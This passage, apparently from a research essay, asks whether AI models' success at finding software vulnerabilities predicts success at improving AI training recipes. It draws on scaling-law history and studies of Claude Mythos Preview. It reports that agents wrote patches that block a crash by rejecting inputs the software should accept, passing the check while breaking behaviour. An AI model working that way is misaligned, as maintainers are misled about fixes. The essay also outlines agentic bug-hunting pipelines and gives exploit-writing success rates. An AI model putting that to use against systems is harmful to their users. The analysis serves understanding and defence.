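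Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many small models to find the best balance between model size (*N*) and training data (*D*) for a given amount of compute (*C*). They concluded that the ideal *N* grows as *C*<sup>0.73</sup> and the ideal *D* only as *C*<sup>0.27</sup>, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. The rule influenced the size of OpenAI's GPT-3 and several later models. GPT-3, Jurassic-1, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 175 billion to 530 billion parameters, but all four were trained on 270 to 300 billion tokens.

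Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and found that the exponents for parameters and tokens should both be about 0.5. With ten times the compute, a model should therefore have about 3.2 times as many parameters and be trained on about 3.2 times as many tokens. They tested this rule by training a model called Chinchilla using about as much compute as Gopher.

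| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (*N*) | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens (*D*) | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | About 1 | 20 |
| Compute from 6*ND* | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 5.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP |
| Score on MMLU, an exam-style benchmark | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The 6*ND* approximation exaggerates the difference in training compute between Gopher and Chinchilla, since Hoffmann and colleagues put Gopher's actual budget at 5.76 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, and because it had a quarter of the parameters, it also needed much less compute to run.

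Their fitted equation for the loss shows where Gopher went wrong:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*<sup>0.339</sup> + 410.7/*D*<sup>0.285</sup>

The first term is the loss that no model could avoid, the second is the loss added by having too few parameters, and the third is the loss added by training on too little text. For Gopher the second term is about 0.05 and the third about 0.22, so most of the avoidable loss came from a shortage of text. For Chinchilla they are about 0.09 and 0.14, a smaller total. A later reanalysis corrected minor errors in the fitted constants, but Chinchilla's total is still smaller.

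Gopher and Chinchilla also differed in their optimiser, numerical precision and the way they split text into tokens, so the new balance between model size and training data cannot explain all of Chinchilla's improvement. A cleaner test at 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP compared a model of 4.74 billion parameters, the size given by Kaplan's rule, with one of 2.80 billion, and the smaller model performed better.

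#### Why nobody noticed

The old rule appeared to work because larger models performed better than smaller ones. Developers could usually afford to train a model at full scale only once, so nobody had a 70-billion-parameter model with Gopher's training budget to compare with Gopher, and the waste did not show up in any result.

The original measurements also looked convincing. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) reproduced Kaplan's result and then removed the sources of error one at a time. Their reproduction gave an exponent for *N* of about 0.85, close to the 0.88 that Kaplan's data gave before an adjustment for batch size. The incorrect law fitted their measurements almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.99.

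Kaplan and colleagues had left out the computation in the network's final layer, which is a small share of the total in a large model but most of it in the smallest ones. Including it brought the exponent down to 0.70. For every model, they had also increased the optimiser's step size gradually over the first 3,000 training steps. This warm-up was too long for small models and made them appear to need more text than they did. Shortening it brought the exponent to 0.60. Once Porian and colleagues also tuned the batch size and other optimiser settings for each model, the exponent was about 0.5.

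Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had instead blamed Kaplan's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of different lengths, but Porian and colleagues found that this had little effect on the exponent. DeepMind had fixed the recipe two years before anyone properly explained the mistake, so a search guided by measured results can succeed without a correct theory of why a change works.

Producing evidence of the error took far less compute than training Gopher. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. They found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted every parameter and 0.74 when, like Kaplan and colleagues, they left out the embeddings, which represent the vocabulary. Porian and colleagues used models with at most 901 million parameters. Both teams knew what answer to expect, which made the search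 much easier.

The new rule of about 20 tokens per parameter also has limits. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio minimises only the training loss for a fixed training budget. Developers now often train small models on far more text because small models are cheaper to run. These models are overtrained by the 20-token rule, but that is not a flaw if the developer wants to minimise total cost, because a small model may save money overall when it serves millions of users.

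### Missing ideas

Even with flawless code, no wasted memory traffic and well-chosen settings, an LSTM from 2016 would have been far less efficient than a Transformer. Nobody could have found the Transformer by inspecting the LSTM's code for mistakes, because it was a different design. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers increased efficiency about 77-fold at 2017 compute budgets.

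Some of that advantage might be due to tuning. Researchers have spent years finding good settings for large Transformers, whereas Gundlach and colleagues found little work on scaling LSTMs. They acknowledge that an extensive search for better LSTM settings could narrow the gap. Such a search would be a lot of work for people and is well suited to AI agents, but it would improve an architecture that few language-model developers still use.

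### How the gains are distributed

In Gundlach and colleagues' reconstruction, the move to Transformers and the correction of Kaplan's rule account for 88% of a total gain of 3,360x, measured on a logarithmic scale because the gains multiply. Most of the other changes they examined were worth less than 1.5x each. In the small-scale experiments, the individual gains multiplied to 21.7x, but the measured total was only 7.9x because the gains overlapped.

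These results allow a rough estimate of the combined gain from many small fixes. Suppose an automated search finds twenty changes with a multiplier of 1.05 each. If every change saves something different, the total is about 2.7x. If they overlap as much as the changes in those experiments, it is closer to 1.9x, or about seven months of progress at the often-cited rate of 3x a year. This would be very valuable to a company that spends billions of dollars on compute. It would still be a *one-off gain*, which raises performance once without speeding up later progress, unless the savings helped the company find larger improvements.

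Like the Transformer's advantage, the benefit of Chinchilla's rule is hard to recognise in small proxy runs. At the compute budgets Kaplan and colleagues tested, their rule and Chinchilla's are about equally efficient, and the difference appears only in larger models. Researchers found the error in Kaplan's rule by correctly measuring the trend across many model sizes. Gundlach and colleagues also raise the possibility that some algorithms do worse at small scale but better at large scale, in which case a search based on small runs would discard them.

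Past rates of progress may also overstate how often researchers found something new. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use a *mixture of experts*, a design in which only part of the network processes each token. The efficiency of these models appears to grow by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but is a constant 2x when measured against ordinary Transformers.

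The pattern may differ for training data and reinforcement learning, which the study did not test. One team claims a 10x efficiency gain from a better dataset. Another estimates that the shift to reasoning models improved performance about as much as 10x more pretraining compute would have, although those models cost much more to run. Nobody has broken these gains down into individual changes in the same way. If they consist of many small improvements to data and training tasks, a search that finds small fixes could produce larger gains than the history of architectures suggests.

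Cunningham and colleagues consider an extreme case of scale-dependent gains, in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to exploit them. Even if automated research suddenly produced much better algorithms, the gains would be limited until the supply of compute caught up. They also suggest a more hopeful explanation, that gains may have depended on scale because researchers developed algorithms to suit growing compute budgets. If so, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips might direct its search towards improvements that work at its current scale. The historical record can't show how many of those exist, because compute budgets grew throughout the period.

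## How AI systems find flaws in software

The idea that AI systems could find flaws in training recipes rests largely on the flaws they have already found in ordinary software. A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets someone make a program do something its makers meant to prevent, such as opening another user's files. Security teams have long automated part of the search with *fuzzing*, in which a tool feeds a program many random or malformed inputs and checks for crashes. Google launched a fuzzing service, OSS-Fuzz, in 2016. By August 2023 it had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 flaws in 1,000 projects, according to Help Net Security's *Code review used to be the only way to catch these bugs*.

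A fuzzer needs no information about what a program is for, whereas a language model can read the code and reason about its purpose. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.6 found vulnerabilities by studying past fixes and looking for similar mistakes that nobody had corrected, or by understanding a piece of logic well enough to work out which input would break it.

### How a search runs

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's researchers searched for bugs with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company announced in April 2026. They put the software and its source code on an isolated system with no internet access. The model then rated each file from 1 to 5 by how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. A file that only defined constants would get a 1, while one that processed data from the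 internet might get a 5. Separate agents started on the highest-rated files, each with a different file so that they wouldn't all report the same bug.

Each agent reads its code and infers what the code is meant to guarantee. It guesses where the guarantee might fail, runs the program to test the guess, and tries again if the guess was wrong. When it finds a bug, it writes a report with an input that triggers it. Another agent then judges whether the bug is real and important enough to pass on.

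A 16-year-old bug in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, came from a guarantee that the code relied on but did not enforce. FFmpeg divides each video frame into slices and keeps a table of which slice each part of the picture belongs to. One number in the table means "no slice", so the code is safe only if no real slice has that number. Normal videos have only a few slices per frame and never come close to it, but the code did not limit the number of slices. Developers had fuzzed FFmpeg heavily for years without finding the bug, probably because a random file is very unlikely to contain enough slices. Someone who reads the code and notices the special number can check whether a real slice could reach it.

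Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors like this one, in which a program reads or writes memory it should not, partly because they are easy to check. A tool called AddressSanitizer detects them as the program runs. The team sent Firefox's developers 112 bugs found by Opus 4.6, and all were real. The early results therefore come mostly from the kind of bug with the best checker, which matters for any comparison with AI design, where checks can be slow and expensive.

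### What changed in 2026

Mythos Preview's best-known discovery is a 27-year-old bug in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The bug combined two mistakes and let an attacker crash an OpenBSD machine over the internet. The first mistake was a missing check that usually did no harm. The second could cause a crash, but only under a condition that looked arithmetically impossible. The missing check made that condition possible. A reviewer who noticed only one of the mistakes could easily have dismissed it.

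The search that found it took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed.

Earlier models could also find bugs, but fewer. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects and grades the crashes they cause on a five-level scale. At the two lowest levels, Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes and Mythos Preview caused 595. Anthropic had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for this work, and Carlini and colleagues attribute the improvement to general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. This is some reason to expect similar gains on other technical work.

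Some of these discoveries may not have needed such a capable model. Bruce Schneier and David Lie report in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security) that the security company Aisle reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper, publicly available models. But reproducing a published discovery is easier than making it, because the searcher already knows there is something to find.

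Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations through *Project Glasswing*, a programme meant to let them fix important software before similar models became widely available. By 22 May those organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in their own software, according to *Enklare AI-verktyg hittar samma buggar som Mythos*, an article in the Swedish electronics magazine Elektroniktidningen. Anthropic had also scanned more than a thousand open-source projects and counted 23,019 possible bugs of all kinds. It projected that about 3,900 serious vulnerabilities would remain after experts removed the false alarms.

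### How many findings are real

In April, Anthropic said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities, but its contractors had reviewed only 198 of the reports. Their severity ratings matched the model's exactly in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. Tom's Hardware objected in *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* that the company had extrapolated its headline number from this sample. Schneier and Lie added that agreement about severity does little to show how often the model raises false alarms. They cited research on similar models in which an AI that caught nearly every real bug also reported plausible vulnerabilities in code that developers had already fixed.

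Much more evidence is now available. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard with running totals for open-source software, covering Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

| Stage | Findings by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
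| Patched | 629 |

The outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the more than 6,000 candidates they reviewed. That is a strong result, but the rate may not hold for all the candidates, because the firms had reviewed only about a sixth of them and Anthropic's policy is to send the firms the most serious findings first. The confirmed total also includes bugs that someone had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code. Of the 5,087 reports to maintainers, 3,225 went out without the same independent check.

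The number of patches is better evidence that findings mattered, though it lags behind the discoveries. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the totals as of May, when Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and knew of 97 patches. By November the number of patches had grown more than sixfold but was still only about 12% of the reports. Anthropic says human review is the step that limits how many findings it can disclose.

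Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared Anthropic's claims with its public record about five months into Project Glasswing. Of the vulnerabilities that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that severe. This gap is a more serious problem for the early headline than the sample size, because it suggests that Anthropic's contractors may also have overrated severity.

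Garrity also doubted the true-positive rate, since the record listed 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones. That comparison is less persuasive because, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a finding can count as withdrawn if it repeated a known issue or if someone edited its details and created a new entry. Still, Anthropic lowered three of its totals in November after it discovered that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates.

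Mythos's results were less impressive on curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. It reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but curl's maintainers accepted only one and rated its severity as low. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, concluded that the excitement about the model was mainly marketing. He still considers AI tools much better than older code analysers. Curl had already used several AI tools to remove two or three hundred bugs, so there may have been little left for Mythos to find.

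The raw count of detected flaws can shrink greatly before anyone sends a report. The security company Theori had AI agents build 28 applications, then scanned them with its own testing platform. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, the initial 8,827 detections fell to 434 after Theori merged duplicates and confirmed the remaining problems with working demonstrations. The share that remained, about 5%, does not measure the platform's accuracy because many of the detections were duplicates.

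### Bugs that don't crash

Many serious bugs never cause a crash. If a hospital's software shows a patient's records to the wrong employee, the program may otherwise run normally, and a fuzzer that checks only for crashes will miss the bug.

NOVA, an automated system from Palo Alto Networks' research group Unit 42, ran the largest reported search for bugs of this kind. Help Net Security reports that NOVA read the source code of 3,915 open-source projects over two months and found 14,090 vulnerabilities. Only 8% were types that fuzzers are good at finding. The rest included missing permission checks and ways to make a program run an attacker's commands. Just 85 matched publicly documented vulnerabilities, most of which became public two to eight weeks after NOVA found them.

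Outsiders can't yet check these numbers. Unit 42 confirmed the findings with its own system and has not named any affected project, published an identifier for any of the bugs, or said when it reported them. More than half of the findings came from language groups that together covered fewer than 100 projects, so a few large applications probably account for much of the total. NOVA's results suggest that AI can search for bugs that don't cause crashes, but they don't show how reliably it finds them.

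### Anthropic's logic-bug study

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) addresses that question more directly with a controlled experiment. It is about *logic bugs*, in which software breaks an *invariant*, a rule about how it should work. For example, a compression program should always restore exactly the original file. If it returns a slightly different file, it has broken the invariant even though nothing crashed. Developers often leave invariants unstated.

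The experiment used 21 bugs that became public between 2016 and 2026. Nine were in the database SQLite, eight in an image library, and four across two compression programs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* reports that the researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 the source code from before each fix and tried four ways of searching it. In the *blind* trials the model had only the code. In the *informed* trials it also had the rule that the bug violated.

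| Method | How it works | Blind | Informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | The model reads code, forms guesses and tests them | 11 | 20 |
| Informal correctness proofs | The model tries to argue that the code is correct and looks for gaps in the argument | 8 | 21 |
| AI-assisted fuzzing | The model helps a fuzzer search for inputs | 0 | 1 |
| AI-driven symbolic execution | The model directs a tool that calculates which inputs lead to which behaviour | 0 | 2 |

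The last figure includes only the bugs that the symbolic execution tool confirmed. The model had found 13 by reading the code before it used the tool.

The researchers ran each method three times per bug and let the model submit up to 1,000 inputs per run. They counted a bug as found if any input produced different results in the old and corrected versions of the software. They assumed that a successful input meant the model had understood the violated rule, although it could have triggered the bug by luck. The poor fuzzing results suggest that this was rare.

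The model could find nearly all the bugs once it had the rule the software was supposed to follow. Without that rule, code review missed almost half of them and informal proofs missed more. A large part of the difficulty was therefore stating what the software should do. Anthropic's researchers similarly identify "forming the hypothesis given only the source code" as a remaining challenge.

The comparison probably exaggerates how much of the difficulty comes from lacking the rules. A large program has many rules, and the informed model received the one that the program broke. That rule defined the correct behaviour and indicated roughly where to look. A fairer test might be to give the model all of a program's rules and have it find the one the code violates.

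The researchers' checker also needed a corrected version of each program, which exists only for bugs that someone has already found and fixed. The experiment revealed another 316 bugs in the old versions of the software, and the team had to use a language model to verify them and remove duplicates. Developers already knew about or had fixed 189 of these, and Anthropic was reporting the other 127.

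#### Did the models remember the answers?

Newer models found more of the bugs. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one, Opus 4.5 found five and Mythos 5.2 found 15. However, the newer models' training data may also have included descriptions of more of the bugs.

To test whether the models remembered the bugs, the researchers asked each one about all 21 without showing it any code. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 remembered none. Opus 5 and later models remembered eight to ten of the ten bugs disclosed by the end of 2024, but at most one of the 11 disclosed afterwards. Sonnet 5 claimed to remember three, which is weak evidence of memory because it was about as likely to claim to remember bugs the researchers had invented.

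Memory is unlikely to explain all the improvement. Of the nine bugs that no model recognised, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Mythos 5.2 did much better on the other 12, finding ten. Some of that difference may be due to memory, but the 12 bugs may also have been easier, since Opus 4.5 found four of them without remembering any. These numbers are small, so they show the direction of progress better than its size.

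The researchers also found bugs that could not have been in the training data because nobody had disclosed them. Code review revealed a flaw in macOS that could give a local user full control of a computer, and another in the update process for Caliptra, a security component built into chips. Both had patches by the time the study appeared. Informal proofs revealed several dozen problems in the compiler for the programming language Rust and more than 100 bugs in the part of Linux that checks whether certain programs are safe to run.

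### Stating what software should do

Writing down the rule a program should follow and testing it automatically can make a logic bug easier to check. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, built an agent that infers rules from a program's code and documentation, then generates inputs to look for violations. The agent found hundreds of potential bugs in popular Python software. Some violations may occur because the inferred rule is wrong, not the program, and Anthropic describes a laborious human review of the findings to avoid sending maintainers false alarms.

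Imperial College London's *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes a similar system, CODE-AUGUR, which inserts the inferred rules into the software and directs a fuzzer to break them. On two benchmarks, it found 34% to 370% more bugs than leading AI agents. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's study, where fuzzing found only one bug even when the model had the rule. The benchmarks contained different bugs, and CODE-AUGUR's fuzzer received feedback on how close it was to breaking a rule, so fuzzing may work much better when a written rule guides it.

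Mathematical proof offers a stronger guarantee than testing. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years of work. But a proof covers only the properties someone has chosen to state.

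Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, argues that these statements never fully capture what people want. Suppose someone proves that a program can't leak secrets as long as its input is safe, and the program then downloads its input from a trusted website. If an attacker takes over the website, the proof is still correct, but it no longer protects anyone because the assumption that the input is safe has become false.

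Saxe distinguishes memory errors, which an AI system can find without knowing what the software is for, from bugs that depend on an organisation's rules. In his example, a hospital allows only doctors with US citizenship to see certain records, but its software also lets nurse practitioners see them. Because the hospital's rule isn't stated in the code, even a more capable model could not reliably find this bug by reading the code. If the hospital had never decided what to do about nurse practitioners, a person would have to make that decision first.

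The most common weakness Theori found in its 28 AI-built applications, at 21% of findings, was that users could overload the system or run up large bills. To detect this, a model needs the number of requests the service should handle, which the code often doesn't contain.

A weak statement of correct behaviour can also make a bad repair look successful. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which AI agents tried to fix 112 security bugs. Patches from the newest model tested stopped the crash about 90% of the time but passed the maintainers' own tests only about 61% of the time. One patch for the programming language PHP prevented the crash by rejecting unusual inputs, including some that PHP is supposed to accept.

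These objections apply mainly to bugs that depend on people's intentions, and do little to weaken the results on memory errors. Saxe points out that, even for memory errors, a search may stop finding bugs either because none are left or because its method can't find the rest. Curl's single confirmed vulnerability is consistent with either explanation.

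## Does skill at finding vulnerabilities carry over to AI design?

Nobody seems to have published a complete argument from AI's success against software vulnerabilities to better AI designs, though several people have stated parts of it. Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill with code. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, writes in Common Dreams that the model's hacking matters much less than the prospect of Anthropic using it to build the next generation of AI. He does not claim that one ability leads to the other. Put together, the argument has four premises:

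1. Looking for vulnerabilities and looking for better AI designs are the same kind of task. In both, the searcher examines a large, complicated artefact for places where it falls short.
2. The abilities involved are general: reading code, inferring what its authors intended, forming and testing guesses, and persisting through many failed attempts.
3. AI systems contain overlooked flaws, as old software did.
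4. Whoever finds such a flaw can fix it and gain something by doing so.

If all four are true, systems that find old vulnerabilities should soon find better training recipes too, as long as developers have the resources to test the proposals.

### How alike the two searches are

Finding flaws in AI design most resembles finding vulnerabilities when the flaws are coding errors. The FFmpeg bug and the gradient accumulation error both broke rules that programmers had taken for granted. An agent could find either by reading the code, inferring the rule and trying an input that might violate it. The comparison also holds fairly well for wasted computation, because a program can time each part of a training run and show which parts take longest.

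Skill at finding vulnerabilities carries over less well to finding mistaken design choices. Programs that followed Kaplan's rule for model size worked as intended, so reading their code would not have revealed the mistake. Unlike a memory error, a training recipe falls short only in comparison with an alternative, and the searcher may have to invent that alternative first, as with the Transformer.

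A model can also succeed in security research despite poor judgement about where to look. A human researcher with the source code follows much the same steps as Anthropic's agents, and most of the difficulty lies in narrowing a huge codebase down to a few suspicious passages. A competent researcher could probably recognise most bugs if shown the right lines, and with unlimited time they could trace every line instead of narrowing the code down. Models can come much closer to checking everything than people can. Mythos Preview may be worse than a skilled person at judging which code deserves attention, but it can follow far more leads, and a false lead wastes little time or money.

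A plausible reason why AI systems automated the search for vulnerabilities before they automated AI research is that even a small training run takes much longer than checking a fairly complex bug. A laboratory therefore can't try every idea, and it depends more on its researchers' sense of which ones will work. This explanation comes from experience of the work rather than from measurement, but it can be tested. If it is correct, models should do best in the parts of AI design where a test takes seconds.

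The automation of vulnerability finding is a better guide to how well AI will find slow code than to how well it will do AI research as a whole. Finding vulnerabilities is only one part of security work, and finding slow code is only one part of AI research. Suppose AI companies published the code that runs their models and paid a bounty to anyone who made it faster, as software companies pay for reported vulnerabilities. People would soon specialise in collecting these bounties, and current models could probably do much of their work. The companies would still need research engineers to choose between competing designs and decide what to build next.

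### Where the hacking skill comes from

Anthropic's announcement of *Project Glasswing* (2026) calls Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities "a result of its strong agentic coding and reasoning skills". Elsewhere, Anthropic similarly reasons that a model able to understand and modify complex software can also find and fix vulnerabilities in it. Carlini and colleagues add that the same improvements made the model better at both repairing and exploiting vulnerabilities.

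In these experiments, the person instructing Mythos Preview needed little security expertise. The prompt was essentially a request to find a vulnerability in the program. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit (an input or program that takes advantage of a flaw) by morning. Mythos Preview was also much better at writing exploits than the previous model, Opus 4.6. Given Firefox vulnerabilities that Opus 4.6 had found, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times.

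Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR point out in *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) that a simple prompt can hide expertise that people used in choosing the problem, training the model or verifying the result. Anthropic's account of the cause is also a judgement by the company that trained and sells the model. A proper test would compare the hacking ability of two versions of the same model, one trained on much less code.

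Other results suggest that part of the skill is specific to security. WeLiveSecurity, a security news site, reports that one team found about 300 flaws with earlier GPT models. The team then added workflows like those it credited for Mythos's better results, and the total rose to about 600. After the team also trained the models on the properties of known vulnerabilities, they found about 1,000. This is a second-hand account of a conference talk, and the team may have spent more on the later searches.

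*How Effectively Do Security Skills Guide Coding Agents in Vulnerability Detection* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment. The researchers tested four models, using five sets of written instructions for finding security flaws, on 100 Linux kernel vulnerabilities that had played no part in writing the instructions. Across 2,000 runs, refining the instructions raised the share of fully correct detections from 6.05% to 11.2%. Claude Sonnet 5 improved most, from 8.6% to 18.4%. The models did not change, so the security know-how in the refined instructions accounts for nearly half of the final 11.2%.

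Someone could write similar instructions for finding flaws in training recipes. But security researchers have a large public record of past vulnerabilities and their fixes, while AI companies keep many of their recipes secret. An agent working inside one of those companies might have a better record to learn from, including years of unpublished failed experiments.

### A common cause is not transfer

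All this evidence is about coding skill producing hacking skill. In Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires*, the newsletter writer Saanya Ohja says that if you understand a messy codebase well enough to improve it, you also understand it "well enough to break it". For hacking skill to carry over to AI design, understanding a system well enough to break it would have to mean understanding it well enough to improve it. That is much less convincing, because a person can find a flaw in a system without being able to design the system.

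The best reply is that general ability may produce both skills, so skill at hacking need not be what improves AI research. If so, a model that becomes a better hacker because it reasons better should also become a better AI researcher. There is some statistical support for such a general ability. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variation. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reported a share of 90% in a similar analysis of 19 models on five older benchmarks.

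These percentages are less informative than they look. The models differ greatly in size and age, and newer, larger ones do better at nearly everything, so their scores would rise together even if developers had trained each skill separately. Benchmarks also overlap in what they measure. The ones in these studies consist of problems with known answers, whereas the best training recipe is unknown.

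A single score for general capability also misses some differences between models. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis, based on nearly the same data as their own scale, that found a second component alongside general capability. This component distinguishes models that are strong at coding but weak at vision and mathematics, a profile common among Claude models. Mythos Preview is a Claude model, so its success at finding vulnerabilities in code may be a poor guide to its performance in research that also needs mathematics.

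Mythos Preview is the clearest example of a gap between the two skills. Anthropic said it could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, but judged that it was not close to being able to replace research scientists and engineers, especially senior ones. The people who made that judgement may have been biased, since they were assessing a possible substitute for themselves. Still, a model can evidently be near the top of one field and well below it in the other. A common cause gives some reason to expect both skills to keep improving, but the size of the gap can't be inferred from it.

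### Whether AI systems still hide such flaws

Researchers have already documented many such flaws, and companies' announcements suggest that leading developers' code still contained others. Cunningham and Rush quote Google DeepMind's report that its AlphaEvolve system made an important piece of Gemini's code 23% faster, which shortened the model's training by 1%. They also quote OpenAI's claim that training work by GPT-5.6 Sol made text generation more than 15% more efficient.

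In Google's example, a 23% speedup to one piece of code cut total training time by only 1%, which implies that the code took up roughly a twentieth of that time. Even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%. An agent can therefore find many flaws of this sort without shortening a training run by much, unless they are in the code where the run spends most of its time.

Old software may also be a poor guide to how many flaws remain in AI design. The OpenBSD bug lasted 27 years partly because it did no harm until an attacker sent very unusual data. Waste in a training recipe costs money on every run, so a company with a compute bill in the billions has a constant reason to look for it. But a run that wastes a tenth of its compute looks normal if every earlier run did the same. AI code is also much younger than OpenBSD's and changes faster, so reviewers have had less time to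 find errors and programmers have had more chances to add them. Nobody outside the companies can say which effect is larger.

### What one fix is worth

In security, the value of fixing a bug depends on how many are left. Lawfare describes whether software bugs are sparse or dense as the greatest unknown in the debate about AI and security. Fixing one of six bugs in a program is real progress, but fixing one of 6,000 achieves almost nothing, because an attacker needs only one of the 5,999 that remain.

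Fixing one flaw in a training recipe helps even if many others remain. If a recipe has 6,000 flaws that each waste 0.01% of the compute, each fix saves that 0.01%. A large stock of flaws is therefore useful to someone improving a recipe, although it is a problem for someone defending a program.

The standard for success is higher in AI design, though. A new recipe is useful only if it beats the one the developer already has, which may reflect years of tuning, whereas a new bug counts as a discovery even in badly written software. An agent can improve the recipe gradually, since each accepted change becomes part of the recipe that the next change has to improve. These gains add up as long as the changes don't overlap in what they save. As the recipe gets better, the remaining savings tend to become smaller and harder to distinguish from chance differences between runs.

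#### Finding has outrun fixing

A flaw also has to be fixable, and current models repair software less reliably than they find its faults. The password-manager company 1Password tested models' repairs in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026). Its researchers chose six recently disclosed vulnerabilities, in Linux, Chrome and four other programs, that could be fully fixed only by changing the code in several places. For each vulnerability, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each wrote 540 patches from prompts of varying accuracy. The researchers then discarded 400 attempts in which the model seemed to have looked up the official fix.

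| Outcome of the remaining 6,080 patches | Share |
|---|---|
| Fixed the flaw and left the program's behaviour otherwise intact | 26.0% |
| Fixed the flaw but wrongly changed other behaviour | 20.1% |
| Left the flaw in place, added a new one, or both | 53.9% |

The researchers had expected more than 67% of the patches to be clean. Even when the prompt contained only verified facts about the vulnerability and how to fix it, just 31% of the patches were clean, compared with 15% when the prompt gave the wrong cause or the wrong direction for a fix. More than a third of the patches that stopped the attack were fragile. For a flaw in a program called Spring AI, for example, both models often filtered suspicious characters out of the user's input, but the lasting solution was to replace the component that ran the input as code.

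These cases were deliberately hard, and 1Password acknowledges that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the models' performance. In response, Anthropic argued that models now write patches faster than anyone can verify them, and that tools should check a patch by running it instead of inspecting it. A milder version of the same problem occurs in ordinary programming tasks. METR reports in its *Notes* that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of recent AI agents' patches that passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark.

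A bad repair to a training recipe is easier to catch in one respect, because developers measure the result anyway. A change that doesn't lower the loss fails the test, however persuasive the agent's explanation is. Success also depends less on diagnosing the cause correctly, as with DeepMind's correction of Kaplan's rule. But the loss measures only part of what developers want from a model. A change could lower the loss but make the finished model worse at following instructions, and a pretraining test would not reveal the damage. Such a change would resemble the patches in the table's second row.

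#### Patches where a simpler design is needed

The programmer Nolan Lawson raises a different problem in *You can just choose how many bugs you want now*. He says agents can now find as many bugs as someone asks for, with almost no effort. But when he lets an agent review and repair code in a loop, it tends to add a separate fix for each bug until the program is a mess. He compares this to epicycles, the extra circles that ancient astronomers added to the planets' paths to correct their predictions. Astronomy eventually became much simpler through a single change of view, that the Earth moves round the Sun, and Lawson thinks agents are poor at making changes of that kind.

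If he is right, agents will tend to find the smaller gains, because larger ones such as the Transformer and the correction of Kaplan's rule were not patches. The Transformer is close to Lawson's idea of a dramatic simplification. A recipe with a hundred small fixes would also be harder to improve later, because researchers would have to work out how each new change interacts with the old ones.

Lawson is describing his own experience with ordinary software, and he warns that his post may be out of date within months. Some of what he says also supports the transfer argument. He expects performance bugs to be among the next targets after the rush of security work. He has also seen an agent build a working implementation of a web standard by grinding through its test suite, which was unusually thorough after years of work on competing browsers. Measured loss is a fairly good equivalent of that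 test suite when the goal is to pretrain a model with less compute.

### Discovery rates in security, mathematics and algorithms

If the skill carried over easily, discoveries in AI design should have sped up at about the same time as discoveries in security. Cunningham and Rush looked for this pattern in public records, treating January 2026 as the date after which AI might have an effect. They used AI agents to collect and analyse the data, and they warn that mistakes probably remain.

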